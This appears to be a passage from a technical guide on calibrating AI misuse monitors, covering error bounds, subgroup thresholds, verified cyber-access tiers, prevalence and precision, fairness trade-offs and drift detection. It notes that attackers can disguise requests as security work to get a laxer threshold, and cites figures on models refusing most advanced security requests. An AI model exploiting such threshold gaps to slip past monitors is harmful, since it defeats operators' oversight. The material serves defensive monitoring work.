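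All of this requires a random sample, or at least known selection probabilities. In another test, Kawano and colleagues made user-rejected responses about twice as likely to enter the labelled sample, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as they added labels, and the intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix this, because the checked items also give a biased estimate of the model's errors. An operator whose reviewers mostly see flagged conversations would have the same problem unless it corrected for how it selected the conversations.

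### No guarantee for every subgroup

Without assumptions, no method, including these, can provide a useful guarantee for every possible subgroup from a finite amount of data. Gibbs and colleagues cite proofs of this by Vovk and by Barber and others.

Part of the reason is that the benign items a monitor flags are themselves a subgroup, with a false positive rate of 100%. Excluding groups defined by their scores doesn't solve the problem, because you can always define a group so narrow that the calibration set contains none of its members. The data then can't show whether the monitor would flag none of that group or all of it.

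A few examples may not be enough either. Suppose an operator has 50 benign conversations from one group, all with low scores, and a 1% budget. Those 50 and the next one might include exactly one conversation with an extremely high score. If the order is random, the chance that it comes last is 1 in 51, or about 2%, which is over budget. Aldirawi and Guo use this argument to show that a fixed rule can't guarantee staying within the budget from those 50 conversations alone unless it stops flagging anything in the group. Their proof doesn't apply to methods that pool data, so borrowing can still help an operator willing to accept its assumptions.

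### Withholding a certificate

An operator can also decline to make a claim about a group. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) builds this option into a system that recommends what to do about medical images. For skin lesions, a serious error is sending someone with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma to routine follow-up. The system certifies an error limit only if an exact upper bound on the error rate is below that limit. Otherwise it reports the observed performance without a guarantee, and it makes no claim about any subgroup that fails its own test.

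With a 5% limit, the overall claim passed, and so did the one for melanoma, which had 302 cases and an upper bound of 4.88%. The system refused the claim for squamous cell carcinoma, despite no errors on the 42 available cases, because the upper bound was 21.6%. It was that high mainly because Li and Yu corrected for about 1,350 tests of different policies and groups. But 42 cases were too few even for a single uncorrected test, which would have given a bound of 6.9%. The refusal didn't affect the overall certificate.

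Nothing passed at a 1% limit. For chest X-rays, Li and Yu calculate that the overall claim would have needed at least 1,233 severe cases with no errors, and they had 366. Choosing a single policy before the test would have reduced the minimum to 459. When a refusal comes with such a number, the operator can at least see how much more data to collect and how much of the shortage comes from testing too many candidates.

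## Using, reporting and renewing the new bounds

A group's error bounds hold only if the monitor applies the group's threshold to the right items, and only while the monitor and its traffic stay much the same.

### Assigning items to groups

Account records can put an item in the wrong group, and so can software that infers the group from the text. Suppose a company gives security conversations a higher threshold than everything else. These invented figures continue the earlier example.

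| Conversations | FPR, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | FPR, higher threshold | Recall, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 8% | 75% | 1% | 55% |
| Everything else | 0.7% | 96% | 0.1% | 80% |

If the software fails to recognise 10% of security conversations, those get the old threshold. As long as its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's scores,

false positive rate on security work = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%

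recall on security work = 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 75% = 57%

The company is now well over a 1% budget, although the threshold itself is correct.

The opposite mistake, treating other conversations as security work, lowers recall. If the software does this to 2% of those conversations, recall on them falls only from 96% to 95.7%. But attackers can cause the mistake by disguising their requests as security work. If they all do this and get the higher threshold, recall falls to 80%, and the monitor misses five times as many attacks.

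When a group is rare, even a small error rate can fill it with conversations that don't belong. Of 10,000 benign conversations, 100 are about security. The software finds 90 of them but also wrongly includes 198 of the other 9,900, so more than two-thirds of the 288 conversations it labels as security are about something else. A threshold that flags 1% of those 288 could flag 3.2% of the 90 real security conversations, if every conversation it flags is one of them.

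### Verified access for security work

A group with a higher threshold attracts attackers, so membership has to be hard to fake. It's often impossible to tell from the text of a request whether the user belongs. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, who might want to fix them or exploit them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April, OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. Anthropic at one time let some manually vetted users work with models that its classifiers didn't restrict.

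Both companies now have tiers. In late 2026 they were as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including checking vulnerabilities |
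| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure |

Everyone else gets stricter safeguards, which on Anthropic's general models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

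Approval alone usually doesn't change the safeguards. OpenAI leaves the reduced safeguards off until an administrator enables them, and users of its coding tool Codex must also switch them on. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, administrators of larger organisations assign access to particular roles or workspaces. An operator that recorded these settings would know which threshold applied to each request. On Anthropic's Team plans, however, access covers every user, including any who do no security work.

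Individual applicants to either programme must verify their identity, and OpenAI also requires them to have a physical security key. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that only selected Daybreak Red customers have access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable security model, and that their API requests must come from approved networks by default.

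An identity check can't show what a verified person intends, and it doesn't help if someone else takes over the account. Anthropic therefore retains most members' data and can withdraw access. By default, Anthropic also has people review the automated safety flags.

Recalibrating a monitor may not unblock the work, because the model itself can also refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests with all its safeguards and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. An operator whose staff complain about blocked work should find out whether the monitor or the model is responsible before recalibrating.

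Anthropic warns that members may still find permitted work blocked. Neither company's description of its tiers gives a false positive rate or recall, so a member firm would have to measure both itself.

### How often a flag is right

Verification probably lowers prevalence, since fewer members than strangers should be attackers. That changes how many flags are correct, even if the monitor's error rates stay the same:

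precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

This table shows the result for 100,000 items a day, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag and works seven hours a day, the last two rows require 13 and 12 people. Each reviewer finds about seven harmful items a day in the first case but fewer than one in the second.

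Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the false flags, they confirm about 20 innocent items a day. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, these would outnumber the real catches.

An operator can set its maximum false positive rate based on how many flags its reviewers can handle. Two such reviewers can handle 168 flags a day, which allows a false positive rate of about 0.16% at the lowest prevalence. Certifying that the monitor stays within this rate takes at least about 1,900 benign items, and recall will probably be lower at the stricter threshold.

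Uncertainty in both error rates also makes precision uncertain. At its old threshold, the security firm measured a false positive rate of 8% and recall of 75%. If 1% of its conversations are harmful, precision is about 9%. But the least favourable ends of the two intervals together give 3%, and the most favourable give 21%.

Brabec and colleagues advise against resampling a test set to match the prevalence in live traffic, because this can make the estimates less accurate. It is better to measure recall and the false positive rate as precisely as possible, then use the formula. They also show that changing the prevalence can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1 score. A published precision or F1 score therefore means little without the prevalence at which it was measured.

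### The dispute over separate thresholds

When prevalence differs between groups, equal recall, equal false positive rates and equal precision generally can't all hold, whatever thresholds the operator chooses. Rearranging the precision formula shows why:

false positive rate = prevalence/(1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits this identity to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. If two groups have prevalences of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both has a precision of 8.3% in the first group and 0.9% in the second. Raising the second group's precision to 8.3% at the same recall would require lowering its false positive rate to about 0.1%.

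*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result for the scores themselves. If a score is an accurate probability in both groups, the groups generally can't have both the same average score for benign items and the same average score for harmful items. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that such conflicts disappear only if prevalence is equal across the groups or the classifier separates benign from harmful items perfectly.

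*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that people with the same risk should usually get the same treatment, which means one threshold for everyone. Error rates will then differ between groups because their risks differ. Forcing the rates to match can mean treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members of another as low-risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

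Equalizing error rates across groups can lead to worse decisions for patients in each group. In the diabetes screening example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), the best policy is to screen every patient whose risk is above 1.5%, but this misses a larger share of diabetes cases among White patients than among Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make the miss rate 0.7% in both groups. However, a White patient with a 1% risk would then get a test that isn't worthwhile, while an Asian patient with a 2% risk wouldn't get a worthwhile test.

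This argument assumes that a given score means the same risk in every group, which is often untrue of a monitor's scores. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that using separate thresholds can be equivalent to recalibrating the scores for each group and then using a single threshold. If benign security conversations score high only because they contain words like "exploit", a higher threshold for them corrects for this and is consistent with treating equal risks equally.

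Separate thresholds can also reflect differences in the consequences of a decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may be wrong when a decision has wider effects, such as the benefits of a diverse student body. Delaying a security team during an attack may likewise do more harm than interrupting a casual chat.

Closing a gap in error rates is a weaker reason for using separate thresholds. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) tried them on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

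| Threshold, Black defendants | Threshold, others | FPR, Black defendants | FPR, others | Recall, Black defendants | Recall, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 44.8% | 22.0% | 72.0% | 49.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 34.3% | 22.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 44.8% | 32.5% | 72.0% | 61.0% |

Both changes reduce the gap in false positive rates from 22.8 points to 12.3. The first does it by wrongly labelling fewer Black defendants as high-risk, and the second by wrongly labelling more of everyone else. An operator who looked only at the gap couldn't tell which change had been made.

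Which rate matters most depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A monitor that blocks users automatically is closer to the detention decision. The operator of a monitor that only sends conversations to reviewers may care more about precision.

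The security firm has a strong case for a separate threshold, because the old one blocks too much legitimate work and the firm can verify its own staff. The case is weaker for a language that a filter over-flags, such as Hindi. Nobody can verify that a user needs to write in Hindi, and an attacker could translate a request to get the higher threshold. Better training data or a second check on Hindi flags would reduce over-flagging without giving attackers that option.

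### When to recalibrate

A new version of the monitor needs a new calibration, because retraining usually changes its scores. Changes to the monitor's prompt or reference data also count as new versions. A new version of the model it watches requires recalibration too, because a probe reads that model's activations, and even a monitor that reads only text may score the new model's writing differently.

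Traffic can also change while the software stays the same. The firm might hire a team that does different work, or its staff might start giving agents much longer tasks. Changes in membership rules also change the traffic. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its programme's single level of access with three tiers, so a threshold calibrated on all the earlier members might not suit the new Red Team tier.

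Some changes have no obvious date, so the operator also has to watch the error rates. The false positive rate is fairly easy to track because reviewers already label the flagged items and, when harm is rare, the operator can treat nearly all unflagged items as benign. Tracking recall requires labelling a sample of the unflagged items as well.

### Watching a rate without false alarms

Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval every week causes too many false alarms. If the firm adds the same amount of data each week for 20 weeks and recomputes a 95% interval from all the data so far, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the intervals will miss the true rate.

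A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every item, and in at least 95% of repetitions, all of those intervals contain the true rate. So the operator can check the intervals as often as they like and stop at any time.

One way to build it uses simulated bets, like those in Basu's method for borrowing data. To test a 1% budget, a program starts with one unit of money and bets that the rate is really 2%. After each benign item, it multiplies its money by

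2% / 1% = 2 if the monitor flags the item

98% / 99% ≈ 0.99 if it doesn't

If the true rate is 1%, these gains and losses cancel on average, and if it is lower, the program loses money on average. In either case, Ville's inequality implies that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The firm can raise an alarm if it does, no matter how often it has looked.

With a true rate of 8%, the alarm would trigger after about 65 to 80 benign items on average. With a true rate of 2%, it would trigger after about 770 to 940. Being able to check at any time means that more flags are needed to trigger the alarm. It would take six in the first 100 items, whereas a single test planned for 100 items would need only four.

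To get an interval, the program tests every possible rate and spreads its bets evenly over all the alternatives. After k flags in n items, the interval contains every rate for which

probability of exactly k flags in n items > 1 / (20 × (n + 1))

For 8 flags in 100, this interval runs from 1.9% to 20.2%, compared with 3.5% to 15.2% for the exact interval at a fixed sample size.

As with the earlier intervals, related messages undermine these guarantees, so the firm should count sessions or take one item per person.

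The bets can also be slow to detect a change after a long quiet period, because the program has lost nearly all its money by then. The firm could start a new bet each month and raise the alarm at 240 units instead of 20. The chance of a false alarm across a year's twelve bets would be at most 5%. Detecting a rise to 2% would take about 1,400 to 1,600 items on average if the rise came at the start of a month.

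### Keeping scores comparable across versions

A new monitor version creates a problem when several systems use its scores at different thresholds. For example, one may block at 0.9 while another sends an alert at 0.7. Berlin addresses this at Cisco by converting each version's scores to a fixed scale based on false positive rates.

The method sorts the new version's scores on benign data and estimates the false positive rate at each score. It then replaces each score with a calibrated score that corresponds to a fixed false positive rate, such as 0.5 for a rate of 0.1%. Every new version gets its own conversion, so the other systems can keep their thresholds.

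Berlin fitted the conversion for the fraud detector mentioned earlier on 59,706 legitimate transactions and tested it on 139,315 others.

| Calibrated score | Intended false positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The relative error was at most 2.3% for the first three and 7.2% for the last. The last result depends on only 13 flags, so it is less certain than it looks. Berlin reports that 24 of the transactions used for fitting share the highest score, so the lowest possible rate above zero on those data would be 0.04%. But the same data supposedly gave a rate of 0.01% at a score of 0.7, so the two figures can't describe the same scores.

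The test also used only one version of one detector. It shows that the conversion worked on new data from the same source, but not that thresholds stay accurate as a monitor is repeatedly retrained.

Small populations can't support the full scale. Berlin's rule for the number of benign items is

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

where p is the intended false positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 items, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. The security firm has 100. If it used a conversion fitted on general chat instead, a score of 0.5 would no longer mean 0.1% on its own traffic.

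The conversion also uses only benign data, so the operator has to measure each new version's recall separately.

### What to report

Anyone who relies on the new bounds needs to know exactly what those bounds cover. Suppose the security firm took one conversation from each of 100 staff and set its threshold at the highest of the 100 scores. Its report could look like this.

| What to state | Example |
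|---|---|
| Population | English conversations about security by the firm's verified staff |
| Unit | A whole conversation, scored by its highest-scoring message |
| Sampling | One random benign conversation per person, November 2026; 20 harmful conversations, 15 of them synthetic |
| Counts | 0 of 100 benign and 11 of 20 harmful conversations above the cutoff |
| Threshold source | Highest of the 100 benign scores, under a rule fixed in advance |
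| Interval method | Clopper–Pearson, each at 95%: false positive rate at most 3.0%; recall 32% to 77% |
| What the intervals omit | Wrong labels, later changes in traffic, and differences between the test attacks and real ones |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or earlier if the monitor, the model or the membership rules change |

The counts let readers recompute the intervals if they prefer another method or think the conversations are related. If the report gives precision, it should also give the prevalence and its source. It should name any groups with too few items for a bound, list their counts, and note that its claims don't cover them.

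The expiry date is partly a judgement, because nobody can calculate when traffic will change. After that date, the firm can keep using the threshold, but it shouldn't quote the bounds as current until it has tested the monitor on new conversations.
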